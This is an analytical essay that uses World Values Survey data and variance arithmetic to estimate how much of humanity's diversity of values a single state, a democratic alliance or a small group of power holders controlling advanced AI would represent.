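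A questionnaire can also omit questions because of who wrote it. *Dimensions and Dynamics of National Culture* (Beugelsdijk and Welzel, 2018) describes how Asian researchers in the 1980s designed their own survey to correct for a possible Western bias in Hofstede's. They found a dimension of difference between countries that his questions had missed, which includes perseverance and thrift and which Hofstede later called long-term orientation. They also failed to find one of his original four dimensions. The World Values Survey began in Europe, which gives some reason to suspect that it has similar gaps.

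Other questions are missing because hardly anyone has had a reason to ask them. Whoever controls advanced AI might have to decide whether digital minds, meaning AI systems that may have experiences, can own property or be switched off, who may settle other planets, and whether to fill distant regions of space with people or leave them untouched. No cross-national values survey has a long record of answers to such questions. If interviewers asked them now, many people would make up an answer on the spot. The answers would be mostly noise, so the country share would be low, but that would be almost no evidence of how people would disagree after years of debate.

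Once such questions become urgent, opinion could divide by personal temperament, in which case every country would contain the full range of views. But if opinion followed religious doctrine or official ideology, most of the disagreement could lie between countries. Divisions between countries can develop quickly, as they did over homosexuality.

### Whether countries are growing apart

Jackson and Medvedev measured how far apart countries' average answers were in each of the seven waves of the World Values Survey between 1981 and 2022. They used the 40 questions about values that appeared in every wave, with answers from 406,185 people in 76 national cultures. For each question, they converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1, calculated each country's average, and took the standard deviation of those averages. The standard deviation grew over time for 27 of the 40 questions.

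The largest increases were in what Welzel calls emancipative values, which put individual freedom ahead of obedience to the group. The table shows four of them. The right-hand column shows what a country share of 10% would become if variation within countries stayed the same. It uses the square of the increase because the country share depends on variance.

| Question | Increase in the standard deviation between countries | A country share of 10% would become |
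|---|---|---|
| Whether homosexuality is justifiable | 141% | 39% |
| Whether prostitution is justifiable | 94% | 29% |
| Whether euthanasia is justifiable | 61% | 22% |
| Whether children should learn obedience | 42% | 18% |

Countries sometimes moved in opposite directions. The share of Australians who thought obedience important for children fell from 39% to 18%, while among Pakistanis it rose from 32% to 49%. In other cases they moved the same way at different speeds. On the scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada between 2000 and 2020, and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew from 0.20 to 0.30.

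The percentages in the table probably exaggerate the change, because the early waves covered few countries. One of Jackson and Medvedev's analyses included 11 countries from the first wave and 52 from the last. When Jackson and Medvedev followed the same 33 countries from the 1990s onwards, the countries' values still diverged, but only by about 0.01 on the scale from 0 to 1. That divergence happened between the 1990s and the 2000s, with no significant change afterwards. Their models suggest that divergence has slowed but not stopped.

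While the world as a whole diverged, neighbours became more alike. The association between two countries' geographic closeness and the similarity of their values rose from 0.16 in the first wave to 0.35 in the seventh. South Korea and Singapore now resemble each other more than they resemble rich Western countries, which have moved furthest from everyone else. Members of the European Union also converged with each other between 1992 and 2011 but diverged from European countries outside it, according to a study cited in *Is modernization widening cultural differences?* (Talhelm, 2026). So if these trends continue, an alliance of neighbouring states will contain a shrinking share of the world's variation in values.

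Talhelm's proposed explanation is that as countries modernize, wealth gives people choices, which they sometimes use to pursue values they already had. Many people assume instead that modernization weakens every traditional culture in the same way. Talhelm reports that the standard deviation between countries rose by 28% across all 40 values, but that figure comes from Jackson and Medvedev's analysis, so it doesn't independently confirm that analysis.

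Talhelm's new evidence comes from China, where southern provinces traditionally grew rice and northern ones wheat. Rice farmers had to share irrigation and labour, which may be why people in rice areas depend more on family and community. Talhelm used census data on divorce, living alone and three-generation households to score how collectivistic each province was. The correlation between these scores and rice farming rose from 0.18 in 1982 to 0.38 in 2020. Average income grew slightly faster in the rice provinces, so the provinces should have become more alike if growth simply made people more individualistic.

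This evidence is suggestive but not strong. China has only about thirty provinces, so each correlation is uncertain by nearly 0.2. A correlation also measures how closely two things go together, not how large the differences are, so it could rise because other differences between provinces shrank. Talhelm expects modernization to make countries more alike in behaviour that depends on money, such as living alone, but less alike in attitudes. His Chinese scores are based on the kind of behaviour he expects to converge.

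### Generations

To study change over time, Beugelsdijk and Welzel divided 495,011 people in 110 countries, born between 1900 and 1999, into five generations. They compared the generations on three dimensions: collectivism to individualism, duty to joy, and distrust to trust. Younger generations were more individualistic and put more weight on joy, especially where living conditions had improved. Trust showed no clear trend.

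But about half of the variation in national orientations was specific to each country and persisted from one generation to the next. In a simple version of this pattern, young Swedes are more individualistic than old Swedes and young Egyptians are more individualistic than old Egyptians, but the gap between the two countries stays the same. (Like the 70% that Inglehart's two dimensions explain, the half is a share of the differences between countries' scores, not of the differences among all people.) Parallel movement of this kind doesn't contradict Jackson and Medvedev, because countries can move in parallel on broad dimensions while their opinions on particular questions, such as homosexuality, spread apart.

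Generational change also makes some of a country's present variety temporary. Where old and young people disagree, the older outlook may disappear with the people who hold it. An AI system that locked in a country's mix of values in 2030 would preserve opinions that the country might no longer contain in 2070. A system that followed the country's public opinion from year to year could instead drop the older outlook when it survived only abroad.

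### Whether people within countries have also grown apart

Countries can move apart without the country share rising, as long as people within countries move apart just as much. On a yes/no question, variation between countries and variation within them also affect each other. Suppose 10% of people accept homosexuality in each of two countries of equal size, and opinion then changes in only one of them.

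| Acceptance in the two countries | Variance within countries | Variance between countries | Country share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 10% | 0.09 | 0 | 0% |
| 10% and 50% | 0.17 | 0.04 | 19% |
| 10% and 70% | 0.15 | 0.09 | 38% |
| 10% and 90% | 0.09 | 0.16 | 64% |

At first the changing country becomes more divided, and variation grows both within and between countries. Later a new consensus forms there, and variation within countries shrinks while the gap between them keeps growing. The same social change can therefore raise the country share slowly at first and steeply later.

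Jackson and Medvedev found no general trend in variation within countries, which seems to be rising in some and falling in others. Together with the growing differences between countries, this suggests that the country share has risen since the 1980s, most of all for sexual morality and obedience. But they measured variation within and between countries separately and did not publish the ratio. A proper test would calculate the country share for each survey wave, using the same countries and the same correction for noise.

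They also found that countries with more internal agreement tend to differ more from the rest of the world. Most Swedes and Norwegians have come to accept divorce and abortion, and people in China and Ghana have come to agree on other values. India and South Africa are more divided, and their averages are closer to those of other countries. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because a country whose average is near the end of a scale has little room for disagreement, as the last row of the table shows. The pattern matters just as much for the control of AI, because a state that moves towards consensus on a question can lose variety and move away from the world average at the same time.

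## Calculating what one state or a democratic alliance would contain

If a state's internal variance equals the average for all countries, its share of humanity's variance is one minus the country share. Using the country shares from the wave 7 analysis, such a state has 69% of humanity's variance on sexuality, 74% on religion and 91% on science and technology. It has at least half on every topic in that analysis, because no country share was above 50%.

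The rule assumes that the state is typical, but few states are typical on any particular question. It also assumes that the country share describes humanity, although the wave 7 analysis gave small countries about as much influence as large ones. It counts random error in people's answers as real variety. The rule also doesn't measure which views are present in a state or how much weight they carry, because it ignores the state's population and average answer. It therefore gives Luxembourg the same 69% as India, and a state where nearly everyone is more permissive than the rest of the world gets the same figure as a state in the middle.

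### What an alliance adds

The spread of an alliance comes from the formula that earlier split the world's variance into two parts, now applied to the alliance's members alone. With q for a member's proportion of the alliance's people, v for the variance inside that member, m for its average answer and A for the average of everyone in the alliance:

alliance's variance = sum of q × v + sum of q × (m − A)²

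Dividing the result by humanity's variance gives the alliance's spread. The left-hand sum is an average, so new members raise it only if they are more internally varied than the existing ones. The right-hand sum grows only if members' averages differ from each other, regardless of how far they are from the rest of the world.

Suppose the country share is 31%, as for sexuality, and every country is equally large and has the typical internal variance.

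| Alliance | Average variance inside members | Variance between members | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number of countries with the same average | 69% | 0% | 69% |
| Two countries picked at random | 69% | 16% | 85% |
| Ten countries picked at random | 69% | 28% | 97% |

(The lower two rows are expected averages.) Ten countries chosen at random would contain nearly all of humanity's spread in values, but thirty countries with the same average values would contain no more spread than one of them alone. States tend to ally with states that have similar institutions and often similar values, as the short cultural distances from the United States to Canada and Britain suggest, so real alliances are not random samples of countries.

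### Which states belong

A democratic alliance could contain as little as 7% of humanity or more than 40%, depending on which countries count as democracies. The most detailed current classification comes from V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg. It relies on over 4,200 scholars and other country experts. V-Dem calls a country an electoral democracy if it has free and fair multiparty elections and satisfactory freedom of expression and association. A liberal democracy must also protect civil liberties and have courts and a legislature that constrain the government.

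*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 87 democracies at the end of 2025, with 2.2 billion people, or 26% of humanity. Only 31 of these are liberal democracies, with 0.6 billion people, or 7%. For the first time in over 50 years, the United States is not among them. Its liberal democracy score fell by 24% within a year, according to the University of Gothenburg. An alliance restricted to liberal democracies would exclude Britain, Canada and the United States, which builds most of the leading AI systems.

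India matters even more for the total. V-Dem classifies it as an electoral autocracy, meaning it holds multiparty elections but without enough of the freedoms that make them fair. Our World in Data, which uses the same classification, reports that the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025. India accounts for 1.4 billion of the people who lost those rights.

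In the groups below, the United States' treaty allies are the other members of NATO, plus Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand, the Philippines and Thailand. This definition leaves out the 1947 defence treaty between the United States and much of Latin America. V-Dem classifies five of the treaty allies as autocracies: Turkey, Hungary, Albania, the Philippines and Thailand. The "other large democracies" are the six countries outside the alliance that V-Dem classifies as democracies and that have over 40 million people: Nigeria, Brazil, South Africa, Kenya, Colombia and Argentina. Populations are United Nations estimates for 2025.

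| Group | Population | Proportion of humanity |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 347 million | 4% |
| United States and its democratic treaty allies | 1,095 million | 13% |
| United States and all its treaty allies | 1,384 million | 17% |
| Democratic allies and other large democracies | 1,767 million | 21% |
| The same, with India | 3,231 million | 39% |
| All 92 countries and territories in the joint survey file | 6,887 million | 84% |
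| China | 1,416 million | 17% |

Nord and colleagues mark countries whose scores are close enough to a boundary that measurement error could have put them in the wrong category. Nigeria and Kenya, which are counted as democracies, might be autocracies, while Indonesia and Mexico might be democracies. Without Nigeria and Kenya, the alliance that includes the other large democracies would contain 18% of humanity instead of 21%. If it kept them and added Indonesia and Mexico, it would contain 27%, or 44% with India.

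### One question, step by step

The question about homosexuality is a demanding test because countries disagree about it more than about almost anything else in the survey. Respondents rate how justifiable homosexuality is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). *Justifiability of homosexuality*, a tabulation by Equaldex, a website that tracks LGBT rights, gives the percentage in each country who answered 1 to 3 and the percentage who answered 8 to 10. In the calculations below, the first group is "rejecting" homosexuality and the second is "accepting" it.

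People who gave no answer are in neither group but still count in the total. In Jordan, for example, the World Values Survey's *Justifiable* (2023) lists 1,147 of 1,203 people as answering 1 to 3. This matches Equaldex's 95.34% only if the total includes the eight people who said they didn't know.

The American figures come from the World Values Survey's *Justifiable* (2024), in which 592 of 2,596 respondents (22.8%) rejected homosexuality and 1,246 (48.0%) accepted it. These counts are not weighted to match the population, so the percentages are approximate.

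Including the United States, the calculation covers 72 countries and territories with 4.75 billion people, or 58% of humanity. It leaves out India and, among the allies, Britain, South Korea and the Netherlands. All the group figures in the tables are calculated from these published percentages and United Nations population figures. Neither Equaldex nor the World Values Survey published the group figures.

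For the United States and its democratic allies, the first step is to multiply each country's population by the percentage of its people who reject homosexuality. The variance within each country is the proportion who reject it times the proportion who don't.

| Country | Population (millions) | Reject | People who reject (millions) | Variance inside the country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 347.3 | 22.8% | 79.2 | 0.176 |
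| Japan | 123.1 | 15.1% | 18.6 | 0.128 |
| Germany | 84.1 | 13.2% | 11.1 | 0.114 |
| France | 66.7 | 18.0% | 12.0 | 0.148 |
| Italy | 59.1 | 22.1% | 13.1 | 0.172 |
| Spain | 47.9 | 16.2% | 7.8 | 0.136 |
| Canada | 40.1 | 9.6% | 3.9 | 0.087 |
| Poland | 38.1 | 52.4% | 20.0 | 0.249 |
| Australia | 27.0 | 14.9% | 4.0 | 0.127 |
| Romania | 18.9 | 75.0% | 14.2 | 0.188 |
| 14 smaller allies | 72.7 | 31.4% | 22.8 | 0.173 on average |
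| Whole alliance | 925.0 | 22.3% | 206.6 | 0.157 on average |

The second step is to find the variance between members. Poland's 52.4% is 30.1 percentage points above the alliance's 22.3%. Squaring 0.301 gives 0.091, and multiplying that by Poland's share of the alliance's population (4.1%) gives 0.0037. Adding up the results for all 24 members gives 0.016. Poland and Romania contribute nearly three fifths of this, although they have only 6% of the alliance's population.

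The alliance's variance is therefore 0.157 + 0.016, or 0.173. A shortcut for yes/no questions is to multiply the alliance's overall proportions, 0.223 × 0.777, which gives the same answer.

The third step is to do the same calculation for the world. Across the 72 countries, 62.9% of people reject homosexuality, so the variance is 0.629 × 0.371, or 0.233. The alliance's variance of 0.173 is 74% of that. In the alliance, 22.3% of people reject homosexuality, so that view is about a third as common there as in the world (22.3 / 62.9 = 0.35).

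### The groups compared

| Group | People counted | Reject | Spread | Weight of rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 72 countries and territories | 4,753 million | 62.9% | 100% | 1 |
| United States | 347 million | 22.8% | 75% | 0.36 |
| United States and its democratic allies | 925 million | 22.3% | 74% | 0.36 |
| United States and all its treaty allies | 1,097 million | 29.1% | 88% | 0.46 |
| Democratic allies and other large democracies | 1,532 million | 37.6% | 101% | 0.60 |
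| China | 1,416 million | 80.4% | 68% | 1.28 |

Adding 23 democratic allies, with 578 million people, to the United States leaves both the spread and the weight of rejection almost unchanged. Differences between members add about seven percentage points to the spread, but most of the allies are less divided internally than the United States, which subtracts slightly more. Including Britain, South Korea and the other missing democratic allies might change the spread, but not by much. If 10% to 40% of their people reject homosexuality, the alliance's spread is between about 70% and 81%.

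The alliance's autocratic members add more to its spread. Turkey, Thailand, Hungary and Albania raise it from 74% to 88%, because at least half of the people in each of these countries reject homosexuality. The Philippines is missing from the calculation. Admitting only democracies makes the alliance less representative of humanity on this question.

Adding the other large democracies (except South Africa, which the joint file omits) raises the spread to that of the world. The average variance inside members stays at 0.157, while the variance between members rises from 0.016 to 0.078. Much of that rise comes from Nigeria, where 94% of people reject homosexuality. If the alliance excluded Nigeria and Kenya as autocracies, its spread would be 81% of the world's instead of 101%, and the weight of rejection would be 0.40 instead of 0.60. So a borderline judgement about Nigerian and Kenyan elections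 changes the result far more than adding Japan and nearly all of Europe does.

This alliance has 101% of humanity's spread, but most of its people do not reject homosexuality, while most of humanity does. China has the lowest spread in the table, but most people there also reject homosexuality.

The same figures test the rule of thumb. Counting people equally, the country share for rejection is 32%, close to the wave 7 average for sexuality, so the rule gives 68%. That happens to be right for China and not far off for the United States. Other countries are much further away:

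| Country | Reject | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 94% | 23% |
| Indonesia | 91% | 36% |
| Canada | 10% | 37% |
| Germany | 13% | 49% |
| Brazil | 33% | 95% |
| Poland | 52% | 107% |

Canada and Indonesia have almost the same spread but nearly opposite opinions. The rule of thumb is useful for estimating what an average country contains, but a figure for a particular country needs to come from that country's answers.

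### Acceptance instead of rejection

An equally reasonable measure is the proportion of people who accept homosexuality, counting answers of 8 to 10 as acceptance. It uses the same survey question and respondents, but the results look very different.

| Group | Accept | Spread | Weight of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 72 countries and territories | 16.0% | 100% | 1 |
| United States | 48.0% | 186% | 3.0 |
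| United States and its democratic allies | 46.5% | 185% | 2.9 |
| United States and all its treaty allies | 41.1% | 180% | 2.6 |
| Democratic allies and other large democracies | 33.7% | 166% | 2.1 |
| China | 6.8% | 47% | 0.42 |

Americans are almost evenly split over whether to accept homosexuality, so their variance on that question is 186% of humanity's. On whether to reject it, their variance is 75% of humanity's. The figures differ because moving the line between yes and no changes how close the split is to even, and the variance changes with it. Someone could therefore quote the 186% to argue that the United States contains all of humanity's diversity, or the 75% to argue the opposite, without making an arithmetical mistake.

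Smaller changes to the cutoff matter less, at least in the United States. Our World in Data's *Share of people who think homosexuality is never or rarely justified* (2025) counts answers of 1 to 4 as rejection instead of 1 to 3, which would raise the American figure from 22.8% to 25.3%. But an analyst who has the full ten-point answers should use them instead of choosing a cutoff.

The results for weight are more consistent across the two tables. By either measure, American control would give acceptance more influence than it has worldwide and rejection less, and Chinese control would do the reverse. Acceptance is the minority view worldwide, so a minority would gain here from control by the United States or its allies. Many people would welcome that result, but favouring one side of a moral dispute is different from preserving diversity.

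### India's effect on the result

India has more people than the United States and all its treaty allies together, but Equaldex's tabulation has no figure labelled as India's. We can still roughly bound the uncertainty by supposing that Indians answer like people in an Asian country where most people reject homosexuality, such as Pakistan, or in one where few do, such as Vietnam.

| | Indians answer like Pakistanis | Indians answer like Vietnamese |
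|---|---|---|
| Indians who reject homosexuality | 88% | 23% |
| Everyone counted who rejects it | 69% | 53% |
| Spread of the United States | 82% | 71% |
| Spread of the alliance with India and other large democracies | 109% | 85% |
| Weight of rejection in the United States | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Weight of rejection in the alliance with India and other large democracies | 0.91 | 0.57 |

The American figures change moderately, but those for the large alliance change a great deal because Indians would make up nearly half of it. If Indians answered like Pakistanis, the alliance would come close to matching humanity on this question. Including India would make the alliance less representative if Indians answered like Vietnamese people, because without India its spread would be about 94% and its weight of rejection about 0.70. How well the alliance represents humanity therefore depends largely on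 what Indians think, and the only Indian interviews in the joint file were in Hindi.

An alliance that includes India also needs a voting rule. These calculations give every person the same influence, so Indians together have more than four times as much as Americans. If each state had one vote, or votes in proportion to the computing power it contributed, the alliance's effective average would be quite different.

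### A strong leader

Another question asks whether "having a strong leader who does not have to bother with parliament and elections" is a good way to govern. In the World Values Survey's *Political system* (2024), 891 of 2,596 Americans, or 34%, called it very or fairly good. The survey's figure for Russia is 902 of 1,810, or 50%. Both are raw counts.

The American variance on this question is at least 90% of humanity's, whatever people elsewhere think. The variance of a yes/no answer is at most 0.25, when opinion is evenly split, and the American variance is 0.343 × 0.657, or 0.225. The weight of the American supporters has no such minimum.

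| If this proportion of humanity favours a strong leader | Spread of the United States | Weight of support in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 107% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 90% | 0.7 |
| 70% | 107% | 0.5 |

The spread would be the same whether the world's figure were 30% or 70%, but at 70% most Americans would disagree with most of humanity. A high spread is therefore almost guaranteed on any question that divides a country fairly evenly.

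Russians were also much less likely to answer, with about 13% saying they didn't know or giving no answer, compared with 2% of Americans. Without these people, support for a strong leader rises to 57% in Russia and only to 35% in the United States. Some of the Russians who didn't answer may have been afraid to, and leaving them out assumes that their views are divided in the same way as everyone else's. For an alliance or a world average that includes many autocracies, leaving out people who didn't answer could easily move the result by several percentage points.

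### Science

Of the three subjects, science is the one on which a single state could most easily represent humanity. The joint file can't be used here because the topics that Gedeshi and colleagues list include no questions on science, but the wave 7 country share of 9% is enough for an illustration.

Suppose half of humanity thinks science does more good than harm. If the country share is 9%, a typical country's figure is 15 percentage points above or below the world's, as in the earlier example of two equal countries.

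| Group | Say yes | Spread | Weight of the less common view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity | 50% | 100% | 1 |
| One country above the average | 65% | 91% | 0.7 |
| An alliance of countries that are all above the average | 65% | 91% | 0.7 |
| An alliance with half its people in countries at 65% and half in countries at 35% | 50% | 100% | 1 |

In this case, a state chosen without regard to its opinions would usually keep at least 70% of the weight of either view. But choosing the wrong state could still turn an even split into a majority of nearly two to one.

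### Without population weights, and with less noise

Many published comparisons count every country equally. This lowers the estimated share of people worldwide who reject homosexuality from 62.9% to 51.4%, mainly because Iceland counts as much as China. It raises the share in the United States and its democratic allies from 22.3% to 30.9%, because small countries such as Latvia, Croatia and Lithuania, where most people reject homosexuality, count as much as Japan.

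| | Spread, people counted equally | Spread, countries counted equally | Weight of rejection, people counted equally | Weight of rejection, countries counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% | 70% | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| United States and its democratic allies | 74% | 85% | 0.36 | 0.60 |

When each country counts equally, the allies appear to add 15 percentage points to the American spread and to make rejection considerably more common, but they add nothing once countries are weighted by population. Counting countries equally could be right for an alliance in which each state has one vote, but it overstates the variety among the people living in the alliance.

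Correcting for random error, by contrast, reduces only the variance within countries. It assumes that errors cancel out in a country's average, which is only roughly true for yes/no answers.

| Spread on rejection of homosexuality | No correction | A quarter of the variance inside countries is noise | Half is noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average country | 68% | 62% | 52% |
| United States | 75% | 68% | 57% |
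| United States and its democratic allies | 74% | 69% | 62% |
| Democratic allies and other large democracies | 101% | 101% | 102% |
| China | 68% | 61% | 51% |

Noise probably makes up closer to a quarter than half of the variance inside countries on this question, since most people know what they think about it. Correcting for either amount lowers single countries' figures by several percentage points or more, because all of their spread is variance inside the country. The alliance with the other large democracies loses nothing, since much of its variety comes from real differences between its members' averages. The correction also slightly increases what allies add to the United States' figure, but even if half the variance inside countries is noise, all 23 allies together add only about four percentage points.

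## From a population's values to those of the people in control

The figures for the United States, China and the alliances describe everyone who lives there, but a few hundred people, or even one, might decide what the most advanced AI systems do. These power holders, the people whose values steer the systems, could differ from their compatriots by chance, as any small group might, or because some kinds of people are more likely to gain power.

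### One person, or the average of many

Suppose a lottery picks a country, then one of its citizens, and gives that person sole control. On a question with a total variance of 100 and a country share of 15%, the variance between countries (B) is 15 and the variance within them (W) is 85. The choice of country therefore accounts for 15% of the variation in what the winner might think, and the choice of citizen within that country accounts for the other 85%.

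Most variation in values lies within countries, but that wouldn't preserve any diversity if one person controlled advanced AI. It would only make it harder to predict whose values would prevail. *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that power under Chinese control would stay with one or a few leaders of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). In that case, the opinions of 1.4 billion Chinese people would affect the outcome only as far as those leaders chose to listen.

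Now suppose the lottery picks n citizens of the same country, who adopt the average of their answers. They all share their country's departure from the world average, so averaging leaves it unchanged. Their personal departures from their country's average point in different directions and partly cancel. The sum of n independent departures has a variance of n × W, and dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves W/n. So, with s for the ordinary country share:

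country's share of the variation among group averages = B / (B + W/n) = n × s / (1 + (n − 1) × s)

| Country share among single people | Averages of 10 people | Averages of 100 | Averages of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% (science and technology) | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 15% | 64% | 95% | 99% |
| 31% (sexuality) | 82% | 98% | 100% |

If country explains 15% of the variation in individuals' values, it explains more than half of the variation in the average values of groups of six, each drawn at random from one country. Averaging also raised the country share when researchers combined several questions into a scale. The choice of country therefore hardly matters for a single random ruler, because most variation lies within countries, but it does matter for a random committee of a hundred.

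### Votes and divided resources

Committees often vote instead of averaging. Suppose two countries are equally large, and 35% of people in one and 65% in the other would say yes to some proposal. The country share is then 9%.

| Who decides | Country where 35% say yes | Country where 65% say yes |
|---|---|---|
| One random citizen | Yes 35% of the time | Yes 65% of the time |
| The average of 101 random citizens | A compromise about 35% of the way to yes | A compromise about 65% of the way to yes |
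| A majority of 101 random citizens | Yes about 0.1% of the time | Yes about 99.9% of the time |
| Each citizen, with an equal share of resources | 35% of resources go to yes | 65% of resources go to yes |

Under majority rule, the choice of country explains over 99% of the variation in the decision. A 35% minority shifts a compromise towards its view but has almost no effect on a vote.

If each citizen directs an equal share of whatever the AI systems produce, opposing values don't cancel out, and the uses of the resources vary as much as the citizens do. A small minority still directs only a small share. In the earlier example of a country whose average is above the world's, the 0.23% of people who share the view of humanity's lowest 2.5% would direct 0.23% of the resources. If AI makes the country extremely rich, that could pay for many monasteries or nature reserves. But it wouldn't help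 the minority on questions that need one answer for everyone, such as whether anybody may create digital minds.

### An argument about American and Chinese control

In April 2025, in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, Tomás B. asked readers of LessWrong, a forum with many contributors who work on AI safety, to justify the common assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work, would be better if the American government controlled it than if the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) did. Tomás B. is a citizen of neither country.

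A commenter called robo replied that values vary more within countries than between them, and that people shouldn't treat a country as if everyone in it had the same values. Robo gave the example of a disruptive company (presumably DeepSeek) that cares about free software, which anyone may use and modify. Robo thought it was chance that this company is Chinese, since opinion varies widely in both countries.

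The example supports robo's point about single companies. Suppose 10% of American founders and 5% of Chinese founders want to give their software away, and both countries have the same number of founders. A third of the companies that do so will then be Chinese. Finding one such Chinese company is therefore unsurprising, and is hardly any evidence that Americans and Chinese think alike. The company could also have given its software away for commercial reasons.

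Robo then added, as a counterpoint, that differences between individuals can average out in a large group such as a bureaucracy. Robo predicted that a hundred random Americans writing a constitution for an AI would value political self-determination more, and political unity less, than a hundred random Chinese people.

Robo cited no survey of those two values, but the same calculation applies to any question on which two countries differ by a typical amount. If 15% of the worldwide variation in answers lies between countries, the averages of two randomly chosen countries typically differ by about 0.55 worldwide standard deviations. If the lottery picks one person from each, the person from the country with the higher average gives the higher answer 66% of the time. If it picks ten from each, the group from that country has the higher average 91% of the time, and with a hundred from each,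 the order is reversed about once in 75,000 draws. Even if the countries' averages were only a fifth as far apart, a group of a hundred from the higher-average country would have the higher average 80% of the time.

David J Higgs replied that bureaucracies don't consist of random citizens. He doubted that a hundred random Google employees would answer much like a hundred random Americans. He guessed that a national American project, staffed by security agencies, the administration and the leading AI companies, would be closer in values to the average American than a centralized CCP project would be to the average Chinese person. He offered no evidence for this guess and said he knew little about how far Chinese leaders differ from the Chinese public.

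His objection fits into the formula. Suppose the members of a ruling group share a departure from their country's average, perhaps because they all come from one company or one party. Let S be the part of W that consists of such shared departures:

country's share of the variation among group averages = B / (B + S + (W − S)/n)

S, the part of within-country variation that comes from values a group's members share, doesn't shrink as the group grows. If S is 15 of the 85 points of within-country variation, the country explains only 49% of the variation in average values among groups of a hundred, compared with 95% when the members are random citizens. The same state could therefore produce quite different AI systems depending on which of its factions or companies ended up in charge.

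The formula covers selection that differs between groups. If every country draws its power holders from the same kind of people, such as graduates, their values differ from those of their populations in the same direction. Even an assembly of power holders from every country could then misrepresent humanity.

Commenters on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* also disagreed about who would hold power. One expected the culture of researchers, engineers and managers in private companies to dominate in the United States, while Xi Jinping could veto anything he liked in China. Another expected both governments to take control of the projects once AI became powerful enough. A third asked whether the values would be those of a nation or of the half-dozen people who happened to be in the room.

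### Views that a small group lacks

A group of six people will lack many views that are common in their country. If a proportion p of a population holds a view, the chance that n people in power, chosen at random from that population, all lack it is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Proportion of the population with the view | 10 power holders | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten | 35% | 0.003% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
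| One in a hundred | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | almost 0 |
| One in a thousand | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| One in 100,000 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A small group can have most of a country's spread in values and still lack its rarer views. Ten random citizens have, on average, 90% of their country's variance, but there is a 90% chance that none of them holds a given view shared by one citizen in a hundred. A group needs about 3,000 random members to have a 95% chance of including someone who holds a given view shared by one person in a thousand.

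It also matters which population the people are drawn from. A hundred people picked at random from all humanity would include no one with the view of humanity's lowest 2.5% only 8% of the time. If they were picked from the example country, where only 0.23% share that view, this would happen about 80% of the time. A hundred random Americans would include no Hindus about 40% of the time, while a hundred random people from the whole world would include none about once in ten million tries.

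Selection can help as well as hurt. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that the chief executives of Google and Microsoft were both born in India, which a lottery among Americans would be very unlikely to produce. But Indian-born people who rise to the top of American companies aren't a random sample of Indians, and one obvious difference is their education.

### Education

Most people who build or regulate advanced AI have university degrees. *Higher education predicts global cultural similarity to WEIRD countries* (White and Muthukrishna, 2026, *Nature Communications*) tested how well highly educated people represent the world's cultural diversity. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) The study applied the measure of cultural distance to people of high and low socioeconomic status within each country, using World Values Survey answers collected from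 268,992 people in 95 countries between 2005 and 2022.

More educated people were culturally closer to Western Europe and to English-speaking countries such as the United States and Britain. Education had no statistically significant association with closeness to China, Russia or India, so it doesn't go with closeness to every powerful country. Income and people's own ratings of their social status didn't show the same pattern as education, so getting rich doesn't seem to go with the same values as going to university.

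LSE's *Higher education linked to Western cultural values worldwide* (2026) reports that in 70% of the countries studied, highly educated people were significantly closer to the United States in their cultural values than people with little education. For example, Russians with little education were very far from Americans, while Russians with a degree were much closer. The 70% is the share of countries where the difference was statistically significant, and it doesn't measure how large the difference was. In York University's *Globally, higher education linked to ‘WEIRD’ cultural values, York-led study finds* (2026), White stresses that a lot of diversity remains among highly educated people, though it has shifted in a Western direction.

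If power holders in China or India resemble other graduates there, their values are probably closer to Americans' than those of their populations are. Which country controls advanced AI would then matter somewhat less than comparisons of whole populations imply. Less educated people everywhere would also have little influence, even if every country shared control. The similarity between these graduates and Americans also supports the suspicion that Saucier and colleagues' student samples hid some of the difference between countries.

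An older study seems to contradict this. *Can education change the world?* (2018) analysed answers from 139,991 people in 96 national samples and concluded that education amplifies the differences in liberal values between developed and developing countries. But both findings can be true. Suppose people's average scores on a scale of liberal values are as follows, and half of each country's people are highly educated:

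| | Less educated | More educated |
|---|---|---|
| Rich country | 5 | 8 |
| Poor country | 3 | 4 |

The rich country's overall average is 6.5. In the poor country, the more educated are closer to that average (2.5 points away) than the less educated (3.5 points away). But the gap between the two countries is four points among the more educated and only two among the less educated. An international body of graduates could therefore disagree more about liberal values than an international body of farmers would, even though the graduates from poor countries were more Western than their compatriots.

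East Asia may be an exception. One of the LessWrong commenters cited a 2011 article by Welzel that used answers from 87 countries, 15 of them in Asia. By the commenter's account, highly educated East Asians supported liberal-democratic values as strongly as Westerners, and sometimes more so. This matters for AI because many of the world's AI engineers are in East Asia. But it shows only what graduates there tend to think, and a political system can still promote the graduates who think otherwise.

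### Officials and AI developers

Surveys of whole populations can't show how much officials differ from the public, because a sample of 1,500 people will include hardly anyone in high office. Officials have more in common than a degree, since they wanted power and won the approval of voters, party colleagues or a ruler.

In a democracy, party is the easiest of these influences to measure. Desmet and colleagues found that about 15% of the variance among Americans in the 2010s lay between supporters of different parties. If one party supplies all the officials, S in the formula above is about 13, and the country explains about 53% of the variation among groups of a hundred. These figures are rough. The 15% applies to the main lines of division in American opinion, and party would explain less of a whole questionnaire. But politicians are often more committed to their party's positions than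 its voters are, which would make S larger. In a one-party state, voters can't replace one set of shared departures with another, though a change of leader might.

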